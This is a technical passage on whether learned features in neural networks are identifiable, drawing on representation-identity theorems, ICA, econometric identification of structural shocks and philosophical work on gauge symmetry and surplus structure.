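A language model computes the probability of each next token from the activation of its last hidden layer, $\eta(x)$. Every token $y$ has its own vector $t(y)$, and

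$$\log q(y \mid x) = \eta(x)^\top t(y) - A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Classifiers usually have the same form, with classes in place of tokens.

Geoffrey Roeder and co-authors proved in 2021 that if two such models assign the same probabilities on every input, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The reason is short. Pick a reference token $y_0$ and subtract its log-probability from that of another token. The term $A(x)$ cancels, which leaves

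$$\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{q(y_0 \mid x)} = \eta(x)^\top\big(t(y) - t(y_0)\big).$$

If $\eta(x)$ has $D$ coordinates, choose $D$ tokens and stack the differences $t(y) - t(y_0)$ as the rows of a matrix $T$. The second model has its own matrix $T'$ and activation $\eta'(x)$. Since the left-hand sides are equal, $T\eta(x) = T'\eta'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$\eta(x) = T^{-1}T'\,\eta'(x).$$

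Neither matrix depends on the input, so the relation is linear. This requires more tokens than dimensions, a condition that language models easily meet but a classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional layer does not. Nelson and colleagues show that the relation holds even if the model cannot represent the data distribution exactly, as long as the best achievable predictions are unique.

In 2025, Emanuele Marconato and co-authors extended the result to models with different numbers of dimensions, showing that such models agree on a linear subspace. Roland Zimmermann and co-authors showed in 2021 that contrastive training, which teaches a model to place two versions of the same input close together, determines the representation up to a rigid motion. Their result assumes that the two versions differ equally in all directions of the source space, which nobody can check without knowing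 the sources.

Roeder's result establishes statistical identifiability, which is agreement between networks. It does not show that a network represents a concept as a direction. If one network represents a concept along a curve, the theorem implies that the other represents it along a linearly transformed copy of that curve.

### From the last layer to earlier ones

Researchers who train SAEs usually look at earlier layers, which reach the output through further nonlinear steps. Split a network at such a layer into an encoder $f$, which produces the activations, and a decoder $g$, which computes the output from them. If two trained networks compute the same function, then $g(f(x)) = g'(f'(x))$, and so

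$$f'(x) = T(f(x)), \qquad T = g'^{-1} \circ g.$$

In general $T$ could be almost any smooth, invertible map. One network could store a number $s$ and the other $s^3$, if the second network's decoder took the cube root.

Theorem 1 of Nelson and colleagues rules this out by limiting how much the decoder distorts distances. It assumes that $g$ stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most $1 + L$. A cube root breaks this limit, because near zero it stretches distances without bound. The map $T$ then changes distances by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2$, and a map that barely changes distances must be close to a rigid motion. For some rigid motion $U$,

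$$\|f'(x) - U f(x)\| \le c_D\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two activations, and $c_D$ depends only on the number of dimensions $D$. If $L = 0$, the two networks agree exactly up to a rigid motion.

The bound is too loose to be a useful numerical estimate. Its constant is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three. In three dimensions, the bound is below $\Delta$ only if $L$ is less than about 0.0014, which means the decoder can distort distances by at most 0.14%. Nelson and colleagues argue that common training practices, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards preserving distances, but they say their main limitation is that this is difficult to test. Small distortions also compound across layers, so distortions of up to 1% in each of twelve later layers can reach 12.7% in total. The theorem fails if the decoder ignores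 part of the activation, because two networks can then differ freely in that part.

Two other conditions matter for language models. The theorem assumes that the activations fill a convex region, meaning that every point between two possible activations is also possible. Strictly sparse activations do not fill such a region. If every activation uses exactly one of several directions, the midpoint between two of them uses two directions and never occurs. So the exact forms of the theorem and the uniqueness results for sparse codes do not apply to the same data. The theorem also requires identical outputs across runs. For language models, Nelson and colleagues take the last hidden layer as the output, which Roeder's result fixes only up to a linear map. Such a map can stretch, so their argument seems to support agreement in earlier layers up to a nearly linear map, not a nearly rigid one.

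### Using ICA to reduce the remaining freedom

Theorem 2 makes that last gap less important because it assumes that two networks' activations agree to within $\epsilon$ after the best linear map. Whitening both sets of activations reduces the difference to a rotation, and ICA then picks axes in each. By the theorem, the results agree up to a signed permutation, with an error of at most $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$.

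The theorem assumes that ICA converges to an optimum that is unique up to order and sign and around which the score falls off steeply. It doesn't assume that the activations come from independent sources, so ICA axes can be reproducible across networks without being sources. Both constants are inversely proportional to the steepness. When the activations are nearly Gaussian, the score is almost flat and the constants become so large that the guarantee is useless. This matches the sample-size problem for nearly Gaussian sources.

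Theorem 3 adds assumptions about how the data arise to get from agreement to the true sources. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, the map from sources to data must nearly preserve distances, and an autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. ICA on the autoencoder's activations then approximately recovers the sources. Like other repairs of nonlinear ICA, this one restricts the mixing. For example, a strict enough limit on distortion excludes the false map in the second construction, which multiplies distances near the point $(0.9, 0.5)$ by about 1.5 in one direction and 0.66 in the other.

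Some simple images meet the distance condition. If a white square slides across a black background, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets are overly simple.

### How well trained networks fit the theory

They first tested Theorem 1 on pairs of small autoencoders that compressed images of handwritten digits to two numbers. They varied the activation function's slope for negative inputs, taking the networks from ReLU to completely linear. As the decoders came closer to preserving distances, the mismatch between the two networks after aligning them with the best rigid motion fell towards zero, even though reconstruction was imperfect. The steady trend between ReLU and linear supports the theorem. The result at the linear end was expected, since linear autoencoders learn the same principal subspace every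 time.

They then compared independently trained copies of larger models, including the Pythia-160M pair mentioned earlier. The table gives the average mismatch as a fraction of the largest distance between two representations. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. The last column shows what share of the best rigid motion's improvement ICA achieved without information about which representations matched.

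| Models | Best reordering | ICA | Best rigid motion | Best linear map | Share achieved by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

ICA helped in every case, but least on the language model. Nelson and colleagues call the linear match for Pythia excellent, which seems generous because the mismatch of 0.131 is relative to the largest distance, and most pairs of representations are closer together than that. Under Roeder's theorem, the mismatch would be zero after perfect training. For the masked autoencoders, a linear map fits much better than a rigid motion, which suggests that the runs also differ by some stretching. The comparisons for Pythia and ResNet-18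 used only the last hidden layer, so they do not test the claim about intermediate layers of a language model.

Two further experiments tested whether ICA finds useful axes. On four sets of images with known factors, such as an object's colour and position, an ordinary autoencoder's score for separating the factors rose from 0.39 to 0.65 with ICA. The best specialised method scored 0.59. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the training settings, as earlier work on these benchmarks had done, so the result doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues' finding that labels are needed to tell good models from bad ones.

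The other experiment used a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect whether scientists had altered a particular gene, on experimental plates excluded from its training data. Its decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes matters. For all six genes, ICA axes scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than a random rotation of the same whitened data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This comparison isolates the effect of the axes better than the others do. It shows that the ICA axes suit the task, but not that they are the biological sources.

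### Training that stops short

Roeder's theorem requires two models to make identical predictions, but real models' predictions are only close to identical. Beatrix Nielsen and co-authors showed in 2025 that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar last-layer activations. They also proved that closeness under a different measure does guarantee similar activations.

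The derivation above suggests why, because it reconstructs the activation from log-ratios of probabilities, which rare tokens affect strongly. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the token adds less than 0.00001 nats to the divergence. But its log-probability differs by 6.9, and the activations or token vectors must differ enough to produce this. Since the effect on the divergence is so small, training puts almost no pressure on the models to remove the difference.

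### Concepts on curves and circles

Even with perfect training, concepts might not have single directions. The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. One is that an activation is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. The other is that each part lies along a fixed line and only its length varies. The first can hold without the second:

$$x = \phi_1(s_1) + \phi_2(s_2) + \dots,$$

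where each $\phi_i$ traces a curve as its source changes.

In the vision model test, the activations for an elephant and a pink ball add up to the activation for both, which supports the first claim. The test doesn't address the second claim because it never varies a single concept through its range. An elephant is either in the picture or not, so a straight line fits the two cases trivially. The second claim could fail for concepts with many values, such as dates, sizes or positions.

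The months are a plausible example, since the month-related features that Peng and colleagues found trace out a circle. If a layer stores the month as an angle on such a circle, and all twelve months are equally common, the kurtosis version of ICA cannot choose axes within the plane, just as it cannot for points spread evenly around a circle. The meaningful unit is the plane, or the circle inside it, and no pair of axes in the plane is more meaningful than another.

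An SAE would return axes anyway. A low error would not show whether the data contain twelve separate months or a continuous date, as on the quarter-circle. A more informative check is to vary the date in small steps and plot the activations. If they jump between twelve directions, it is fair to describe the months as separate features, but if they move smoothly from one direction to the next, the features are samples from a curve.

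## How economists identify structural shocks from non-Gaussian data

Economists have probably argued longer than researchers in any other field about when a hidden variable recovered from data can be interpreted causally. They can rarely experiment on a whole economy, so they use past records to infer what moved prices, output or interest rates. They call these causes *structural shocks*. Some economists now recover them with independent component analysis, under the same assumptions about sources as in Comon's theorem.

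### One market and two unseen shocks

Take the monthly changes in the price $p$ and quantity $q$ of oil, minus whatever past values would have predicted. A demand shock $d$, such as a boom in manufacturing, raises both. A supply shock $s$, such as a new oil field, raises the quantity and lowers the price. If the shocks are uncorrelated and have variance one,

$$p = h_{11}d + h_{12}s, \qquad q = h_{21}d + h_{22}s.$$

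The four unknown coefficients have to be found from only three numbers, the variance of $p$, the variance of $q$ and their covariance. As with any mixing matrix, this leaves one rotation undetermined.

Suppose that $p$ and $q$ both have variance one and are uncorrelated. For any angle $\theta$, the model

$$p = d\cos\theta - s\sin\theta, \qquad q = d\sin\theta + s\cos\theta$$

reproduces all three numbers. A demand shock moves the market along the supply curve, so the supply elasticity (the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%) is $\tan\theta$. A supply shock moves the market along the demand curve, which gives a demand elasticity of $-1/\tan\theta$. The table shows three of the angles that fit.

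| Angle | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price variance due to supply shocks | Share of a sales tax that sellers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 0.1 | −10 | 1% | 99% |
| 36.9° | 0.75 | −1.33 | 36% | 64% |
| 84.3° | 10 | −0.1 | 99% | 1% |

Requiring the supply curve to slope up and the demand curve to slope down doesn't help, because every angle between 0 and 90 degrees meets that requirement.

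All three models forecast next month's price equally well as long as buyers and sellers don't change how they behave, but they give different predictions for the effect of a new tax. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, drew this distinction in general terms. Forecasting under an unchanged structure requires only the distribution of the observed data, but most important economic questions involve a change in the structure, and answering them requires the structural coefficients.

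### Restrictions from economic theory

The classical solution is to add knowledge from outside the data. Koopmans and Reiersøl show that identifying one equation in a system of $G$ linear equations requires fixing its units and imposing at least $G-1$ further restrictions, typically by naming variables that the equation leaves out. A market has two equations, supply and demand, so each needs at least one further restriction, such as a variable it leaves out.

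For example, if a hurricane shuts oil wells but doesn't change how much oil buyers want at a given price, it moves the market along a fixed demand curve. If the price rises by 2% and the quantity falls by 1%, the demand elasticity is $-0.5$. Finding the supply elasticity requires a different variable that affects only buyers.

The economist can check from the data that hurricanes affect the market. But when there are just enough restrictions to identify the model, the data can't test them, so the economist has to argue that hurricanes don't shift demand. Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against choosing assumptions out of "the desire for identifiability" and wanted them to come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from simplicity.

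They also studied Thurstone's simple structure. With $p$ factors, $p-1$ zeros in each column of the table linking tests to abilities can be enough to identify the factors, but only if the analyst knows where the zeros are. Thurstone didn't know, and sparse coding is in a similar position because it assumes that most coefficients are zero without specifying which.

### Reiersøl's result

Non-Gaussian data offered another way out. Reiersøl (1950), in *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error*, studied two quantities that lie on a straight line but that we can measure only with error:

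$$y_1 = \eta + u_1, \qquad y_2 = \alpha + \beta\eta + u_2.$$

The true value $\eta$ is independent of the errors $u_1$ and $u_2$. If all three are Gaussian, many values of $\beta$ fit the data equally well. If the errors are jointly Gaussian and $\eta$ is not, the distribution of the data determines $\beta$.

Koopmans and Reiersøl print a proof for the case where the higher moments exist. Gaussian errors add nothing to the third moments of the centred data, so those moments come from $\eta$ alone, and

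$$\beta = \frac{E[y_1^2\,y_2]}{E[y_1^3]}$$

whenever the denominator is not zero. Suppose that $\beta = 2$, that $\eta$ follows an exponential distribution with variance one, and that the errors are independent with variance one. An ordinary regression of $y_2$ on $y_1$ gives a slope of 1, because the noise in $y_1$ dilutes the relation. The third moments are 4 and 2, and their ratio gives the right answer. For a symmetric $\eta$, the third moments vanish, and one can use fourth-order quantities instead.

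The economist no longer needs a hurricane, but now has to believe that the errors are Gaussian and independent of the true value.

### Independent shocks in place of theory

A *vector autoregression* predicts each of several economic variables from recent values of all of them. A *structural* vector autoregression treats the prediction errors as a mixture $B\varepsilon_t$ of shocks $\varepsilon_t$. Once economists know $B$, they can trace how each shock spreads through the economy over the following months or years, which they call its *impulse response*. The covariances of the prediction errors determine $B$ only up to a rotation, so economists traditionally added restrictions, such as an order in which the variables can affect one another within a quarter.

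*Identification and estimation of non-Gaussian structural vector autoregressions* (Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen, 2017) and *Statistical Inference for Independent Component Analysis* (Gouriéroux, Monfort and Renne, 2017) instead assume that the shocks meet the conditions of Comon's theorem. The data then fix $B$ up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, so economists can test the traditional restrictions, which they previously had to assume.

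Lanne and colleagues applied the method to US monetary policy. Their data cover 74 quarters, from 1990 to mid-2008, and four variables: the output gap (how far GDP is from its estimated potential), inflation, an index of financial conditions, and the federal funds rate, which is the central bank's policy interest rate. They wanted to know whether a surprise rise in the interest rate hurts financial markets at once, which the usual ordering of the variables rules out by assumption. They went through these steps:

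1. They fitted an autoregression with two lags. A test on its errors rejected a Gaussian distribution at the 1% level.
2. They modelled the shocks as independent Student $t$ variables and estimated $B$ together with each shock's degrees of freedom, which are low for heavy tails and high for nearly Gaussian shocks. The estimates were 10.5, 3.1, 4.1 and 14.4.
3. They traced the effects of each shock. Only two of the four, those with 10.5 and 14.4 degrees of freedom, raised the interest rate immediately.
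4. One of these two also raised output, which a monetary tightening should not do, so they labelled the other one as monetary policy.

The shock they labelled worsened financial conditions immediately, and the effect lasted one to two years. They then tested the assumption of no immediate effect, after imposing other ordering restrictions that the data did not reject. One test gave a $p$-value of 0.052 and another 0.013. They describe this as a clear rejection, but the first result falls just short of rejection at the 5% level.

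The labelling step is also fragile. A $t$ variable has an excess kurtosis of about 0.9 with 10.5 degrees of freedom and 0.6 with 14.4, while the sample kurtosis of 74 Gaussian draws has a standard deviation of about 0.57. The two candidates for the monetary shock are therefore the hardest to distinguish from Gaussian, and the data constrain the rotation between them least. The immediate effect on output that distinguished the labelled shock from the other candidate was smaller than its standard error.

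### Shared volatility

Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian (2022), in *SVAR Identification from Higher Moments*, object that independence is a much stronger assumption than the traditional one that shocks are uncorrelated. Their main example is a volatility that all the shocks share:

$$\varepsilon_{1} = \tau\zeta_1, \qquad \varepsilon_{2} = \tau\zeta_2,$$

where $\zeta_1$, $\zeta_2$ and $\tau$ are independent. In a crisis $\tau$ is large and every shock is large. Such shocks are uncorrelated but not independent. The Covid-19 recession fits this description, as do the calmer decades before the 2008 crisis, which economists call the Great Moderation.

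If $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are Gaussian, the shocks have no preferred axes, like Gaussian activations that vary in length. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 in nine quarters out of ten and 3 in the tenth. The excess kurtosis is then about 5.3 in every direction, more than for a Laplace variable. ICA would return an essentially arbitrary rotation of the shocks, even though a normality test would easily reject a Gaussian with enough data and an economist might conclude that the method applies. If the hurricane is a valid instrument, the traditional method would still find the demand curve, because it needs only uncorrelated shocks.

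Gouriéroux and colleagues defend independence because if structural shocks depended on one another, nobody could change one without affecting the others. Montiel Olea and colleagues accept that independence is reasonable for the basic shocks, here $\zeta_1$, $\zeta_2$ and any shocks to $\tau$. But ICA also needs the independent shocks to add up linearly, and a shared volatility multiplies them.

The independence assumption can at least be tested. In an online appendix, Montiel Olea and colleagues checked whether the squares of the estimated shocks are correlated, which independence rules out. In the example with $\tau$, the squares have a correlation of about 0.24. On US data, they rejected independence in some versions of a standard monetary model but not in others. Lanne and colleagues had supported independence mainly by finding no correlation between the estimated shocks themselves, but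 shocks with a shared volatility would also pass that check. Their more relevant evidence is that they found no sign of changing volatility in any single series.

### Shocks that are nearly Gaussian

Even independent shocks may be too close to Gaussian for the sample to identify them reliably, a problem economists call *weak identification*. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that the departure from Gaussianity must be large compared with the error in estimating higher moments, which is typically large in economic samples.

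Weak identification can make results look more precise than they are. When the shocks are nearly Gaussian, the best-fitting angle depends largely on sampling noise, as with FastICA. The usual confidence interval depends only on how quickly the fit worsens near that angle, so it can be narrow even if a very different angle fits almost as well.

Simulation results are mixed. Gouriéroux and colleagues drew pairs of shocks from Student and hyperbolic secant distributions and found that the usual intervals were about right even with 200 observations. Montiel Olea and colleagues cite simulations by Lanne and Luoto in which estimators and tests got worse as the degrees of freedom rose. Keweloh (2023) found that estimators based on many higher moments are volatile and biased in scale in small samples. The method therefore seems sound for clearly heavy-tailed shocks, but its intervals are hard to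 trust in a sample of 74 quarters with two nearly Gaussian shocks.

### Which shock is demand?

Comon's theorem leaves the order of the sources open, so the method returns a list of shocks without names. Lanne and colleagues therefore call their result "statistical" and not "economic". Under their assumptions, the recovered shocks are the true ones, but they still need an economic interpretation. Nelson and colleagues use "statistical" differently, to mean agreement between training runs.

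Gouriéroux and colleagues named their shocks by comparing them with basic theory. They used 224 quarters of US data on inflation, economic activity and the short-term interest rate. Only one shock raised the interest rate while lowering both activity and inflation, so they called it the monetary policy shock. Another moved activity and inflation in opposite directions, as theory predicts for a supply shock. They labelled the remaining one the demand shock.

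Braun (2023), in *The importance of supply and demand for oil prices*, warns that the labelling "may fail in practice", because possibly no combination of the recovered shocks behaves as theory predicts. The economist then can't tell whether the theory or the independence assumption is wrong. Even when labelling succeeds, an economist who calls a shock "monetary policy" because it lowers output can't then cite it as evidence that monetary policy lowers output. The shock's effect on a variable that wasn't used to label it is still informative.

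### Replies and newer methods

Braun addresses the labelling problem by combining economic theory and non-Gaussian data in one model from the start. He applied this approach to oil, where economists had disagreed for years about how much supply shocks affect prices. Forecast errors for oil prices and production are nearly uncorrelated, as in the table above, so small differences in the assumed supply elasticity led to very different conclusions. Studies that capped the elasticity at a very low value found that supply shocks hardly mattered, while studies with looser assumptions attributed up to 37% of the variation in oil prices to these shocks.

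Braun added the assumption that the shocks are independent to one of the looser models, which has four shocks, without fixing the shape of their distributions. In a scatter plot of price and production errors, the points cluster near two lines, much like Thurstone's radial streaks. Big demand shocks spread points along the supply curve, and big supply shocks along the demand curve. With this assumption, the estimated supply elasticity moved towards zero, and the share of price variation over 16 months attributed to supply shocks fell from 32% to 6%.

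He reports that independence looks reasonable in these data and that at least two of the four shocks are strongly non-Gaussian. If the other two are close to Gaussian, separating them still depends mostly on the economic assumptions. The combined approach has the advantage that it still works when the data carry little information about the axes, but part of the answer then comes from the assumptions.

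Lanne and Luoto (2021) weaken the independence assumption in *GMM Estimation of Non-Gaussian Structural Vector Autoregression*. They require only that the shocks be uncorrelated and satisfy some conditions on fourth-order averages, for example that the average of $\varepsilon_1^3\varepsilon_2$ is zero. Shocks with a shared volatility satisfy this condition, and if $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ have the same non-zero excess kurtosis, a small rotation breaks it. But it holds again after a rotation of 45 degrees, so this condition alone identifies the shocks only among nearby alternatives.

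Changes in volatility can also help. Suppose that in a crisis the variance of the demand shocks quadruples and that of the supply shocks stays the same. The crisis adds three equations, from the new variances and covariance of the data, but only two unknowns, the new variances of the shocks. That makes six equations for six unknowns, which is enough to fix the axes. If both variances quadruple, the new covariance matrix is four times the old one and adds nothing about the axes, so this method also fails when the shocks share a single volatility.

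More recent work tries to measure how well the data can identify the shocks. *Two Gaussians, Too Many* (2026) proposes using a bootstrap, a method based on simulated resamples, to check whether a non-Gaussian model is identified. *Higher-order Moment Inequality Restrictions for SVARs* combines restrictions on the signs of effects with limits on higher moments. In its application to monetary policy, this combination gave a considerably narrower range of possible effects than minimal sign restrictions alone.

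### What carries over to learned features

The economists' disputes distinguish three achievements that are easy to confuse. In the oil market, *identification* means that the data and assumptions allow only one angle. *Interpretation* means knowing which shock is demand. *Invariance under intervention* means that the supply and demand curves do not shift when a government imposes a tax, so economists can predict the tax's effect from the estimated elasticities.

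Lanne and colleagues left out the years before 1990 because monetary policy had probably changed, and the period after mid-2008 because of the financial crisis. They could use independence to identify the shocks within their sample, but not to determine whether the same coefficients would hold outside it.

An SAE feature needs the same three checks. It can appear in every training run without matching a source. It can match a source but have the wrong label, since people usually choose the label by reading the texts that activate the feature most. Even if the label is correct for ordinary texts, we can't infer from it what happens when someone sets the feature to a value that no text produces.

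Koopmans and Reiersøl suggest a further test. If only the sellers in a market change their behaviour, every variance and covariance may change, but the demand elasticity stays the same. An economist who has found the right axes can see that only one equation changed. Similarly, if fine-tuning alters one mechanism in a network, the right features might change in a few places, while rotated features would change slightly everywhere. This pattern would be evidence for the basis beyond the sparsity of the codes.

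The largest limit of the analogy is that interpretability researchers can often experiment directly on a network, while economists can't rerun 2008 with a different interest rate. Much of the work in econometrics is finding substitutes for such experiments. Frozen weights also don't react to an intervention, whereas buyers and sellers may change their habits after a tax. However, a successful edit to a network doesn't prove that later layers use the edited direction as a unit. The effect of an edit can also depend on the rest of the activation, but a linear autoregression gives a shock the same effect in every state of the economy.

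Networks also have the advantage in sample size, because a researcher can collect millions of activations while an economist has 74 quarters of data. But economists usually work with only a few shocks, no more than the number of variables they observe, and they have a theory that predicts the signs of the shocks' effects. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a feature for Supreme Court citations should affect the rest of a network.

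## Do the leftover ambiguities of order, sign and scale matter?

Even with unlimited data and assumptions that hold exactly, Comon's theorem and the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes leave the order, sign and scale of the directions open. If a feature adds $(6, 0)$ to an activation, we can't tell from the data whether its direction is $(1, 0)$ with coefficient 6, $(3, 0)$ with coefficient 2, or $(-1, 0)$ with coefficient $-6$. We also can't tell whether it should come first or last in the list. A sceptic could object that the recovered basis is still arbitrary, only less so than before. Some physical theories also describe one situation in several ways, and philosophers have worked out criteria for when the differences between the descriptions matter.

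### Many potentials, one field

The *electric potential* assigns a voltage to each point in space. The electric field at a point depends only on how steeply the potential changes there, so adding 100 volts everywhere changes the potential and leaves the field as it was. Full electromagnetism has more of this freedom. Its potential $A_\mu$ has four components, one for time and three for space, and the field is

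$$F_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A_\nu - \partial_\nu A_\mu.$$

Adding $\partial_\mu\chi$ to the potential $A_\mu$, where $\chi$ is any smooth function of position and time, leaves the field unchanged. The field gains only $\partial_\mu\partial_\nu\chi - \partial_\nu\partial_\mu\chi$, which is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Physicists call this change a *gauge transformation* and the freedom to make it *gauge symmetry*. Infinitely many potentials therefore describe the same field. Whatever distinguishes them is *surplus structure*, a phrase that Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, credits to Michael Redhead's 1975 work.

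*Understanding Gauge* (Weatherall, 2015) makes this idea precise. Each potential determines a single field, but many potentials determine the same one. For example, the zero potential and $\partial_\mu\chi$, for any $\chi$, both give the zero field. No symmetry of spacetime turns the zero potential into a non-zero one, so the potential formulation treats the zero potential and a non-zero $\partial_\mu\chi$ as different, even though they give the same field. In this sense, the potential formulation has more structure than the field formulation.

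Not every symmetry reveals surplus structure, though. Ismael and van Fraassen (2003), in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, require a transformation to preserve both the theory's laws and everything that observers could perceive directly. Preserving the laws alone is too weak a test, because any shuffling of the situations that the laws allow preserves them. If every such shuffling were mere relabelling, the theory would describe only one possible world. Fletcher (2021), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, discusses this difficulty as a challenge from the philosopher Gordon Belot.

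We can remove surplus structure or learn to ignore it. Dewar calls removing it *reduction*, which means using only quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as the field. He calls ignoring it *sophistication*, which means keeping the potentials but treating those related by a gauge transformation as having the same structure.

Reduction has drawbacks. In the potential formulation, the electric field of charges at rest is the gradient of the potential, so it never circulates around a loop. The field formulation has to add this as a separate law. The chosen quantities can also be too few to capture every physical difference. In a region with a hole in it, two potentials can give the same field everywhere but have different totals around a loop that encloses the hole, and no gauge transformation can change those totals. This difference underlies the Aharonov-Bohm effect, in which particles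 respond to a potential in a region with no field. Ismael and van Fraassen note that removing the potentials seems to make such theories non-local, and Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2018), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, argue that the surplus is essential for representing a rich collection of local fields.

### What stays the same when we relabel features

A dictionary rebuilds an activation as a sum of *contributions*, each of which is a coefficient times its direction:

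$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

For example, suppose $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ has coefficient 5 and $d_2 = (1, 0)$ has coefficient 2. The contributions are $(3, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$, and the activation is $(5, 4)$. If we list the second feature first, flip its sign and double its length, its direction becomes $(-2, 0)$ and its coefficient becomes $-1$, but it still contributes $(2, 0)$. Reordering, sign flips and rescaling never change the unordered set of contributions.

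We should check that this set doesn't leave out too much, as the field did in a region with a hole. Dewar calls a collection of unchanging quantities *complete* if any two descriptions that agree on all of them differ only by the symmetry. The directions alone are not complete, because with the three vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, where $v_2 = v_1 + v_3$, the same point could have the single contribution $v_2$ or the two contributions $v_1$ and $v_3$. The contributions on every input are complete if each feature is active on some input and no two features lie on the same line. The line a contribution lies on then identifies its feature, and comparing the contributions along that line gives the feature's coefficients up to a common factor.

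A realist can therefore hold that the contributions are real, where a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its direction. Two people who label the features differently will agree on which inputs share a feature and on what the feature adds to each activation. They may disagree on whether feature 17 is active, or on which of two features has the larger coefficient, because those claims depend on how the features are numbered and scaled. For example, if two features have coefficients of 6 and 3 and directions of length 1 and 4, their contributions have lengths 6 and 12, so the feature with the smaller coefficient contributes more. Doubling a feature's contribution means the same thing under any scaling, but setting its coefficient to 10 does not.

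Practical methods settle these ambiguities by convention, much as physicists set the ground to zero volts. ICA usually scales each source to unit variance. SAEs with an L1 penalty need a rule such as unit-length directions, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

A direction's sign matters when codes can't be negative. Flipping the direction would require a negative coefficient, so the direction must point the way the feature pushes activations when it is active. ICA allows negative coefficients, so its signs are only a convention, and the score of about $-22$ for GPT-2's "after" component could just as well be 22. Nelson and colleagues compare this to measuring an object's horizontal position from the left or from the right.

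Dewar gives a similar example of a world of gloves, each left-handed or right-handed. Swapping the two labels doesn't change which gloves match, so a reduced theory would record only whether two gloves have the same handedness. On his view, there is no fact about which of the two kinds in one possible world is the same as a given kind in another, but once we match one kind, the match for the other follows. Likewise, nothing makes the positive end of a component in one ICA run correspond to the positive end in another, but once we match one end by looking at its inputs, the match for the other end follows.

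Comon's theorem also leaves a constant shift of each source undetermined, which people often overlook because they subtract the mean. This shift does change the contributions. Suppose a source is 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest. After subtracting its mean of 1, it is $-1$ on most tokens and 9 on the others, so it contributes on every token. A realist about contributions has to decide which value counts as "off". Sparse coding fixes that value, since shifting a rarely active feature would make it active on nearly every input.

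We could also keep the ordered list of features and treat its reorderings as equivalent, in the spirit of sophistication. Researchers already do this when they store a dictionary as a matrix and match features before comparing runs. Choosing this over reduction makes little difference. Dewar proves that the reduced and sophisticated versions of his glove theory are equivalent in a precise sense, and Bradley and Weatherall (2025) argue in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* that his distinction between reduction and the main form of sophistication has no physical or philosophical importance.

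### When the activations rotate

The contributions are not fixed in every respect. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, every activation $x$ becomes $Qx$, and

$$Qx = z_1 (Q d_1) + z_2 (Q d_2) + \dots$$

The coefficients stay the same, while the directions and contributions rotate with the activations. On the axes from the report's first example, the contributions $(3, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$ become $(5, 0)$ and $(1.2, -1.6)$, and the next layer's weights change from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, -1)$. Both before and after the rotation, the layer computes 10 from the first contribution and 4 from the second.

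Non-Gaussian or sparse data can therefore single out directions relative to the activations, but they don't make the stored coordinates of the residual stream meaningful. A feature's first coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, just as an absolute voltage depends on the choice of ground. The cosine between two features and the value the next layer reads from a feature don't depend on the axes. The cosine stays the same because normalisation restricts changes of axes to rotations. If any invertible matrix were allowed, the angle between two features would also depend on the axes.

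This rotation meets both of Ismael and van Fraassen's conditions if we take the network's computation as the laws and its outputs as what we observe. In principle, it is also harmless for the recovery methods. Kurtosis and reconstruction error stay the same when the activations and directions rotate together, so rotating the activations rotates the best solution in the same way. In practice, an SAE trained with Adam may reach a different solution.

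The hidden layer of an MLP is different, because rotating it changes what the network computes. So a claim that a feature lies along a particular neuron is meaningful there. ReLU neurons have nearly the same leftover ambiguities as sparse features. We can reorder them, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, without changing the network's output. But we can't flip a neuron's sign, since ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

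### Where relabelling ends

Other ambiguities do change the contributions. Suppose two sources are Gaussian with equal variance, so the data can't fix the axes in their plane. Take one input with source values $(1, 0)$ and another with $(1, 1)$. On these axes, both inputs have the same amount of the first source. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the second input has twice as much of the first source as the other. Both descriptions fit any amount of data equally well, but they differ on what the two inputs have in common.

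One could still treat all such rotations as relabelling. The plane would then be the real object, and the only fact about an input would be its position in the plane. This view is consistent, but it gives up on individual features within the plane. It may also discard a real difference, as it would in the economists' oil market, where angles that fitted the data equally well implied different effects of a sales tax.

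Ismael and van Fraassen illustrate the difference with two buckets. In Newton's physics, a rotating bucket and a bucket at rest look the same if both are empty, but they would behave differently if filled with water. We shouldn't treat them as one situation just because nobody has filled them. The angles in the oil market are like the empty buckets, and so are the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries for colours and shapes, which fit equally well until the strengths vary.

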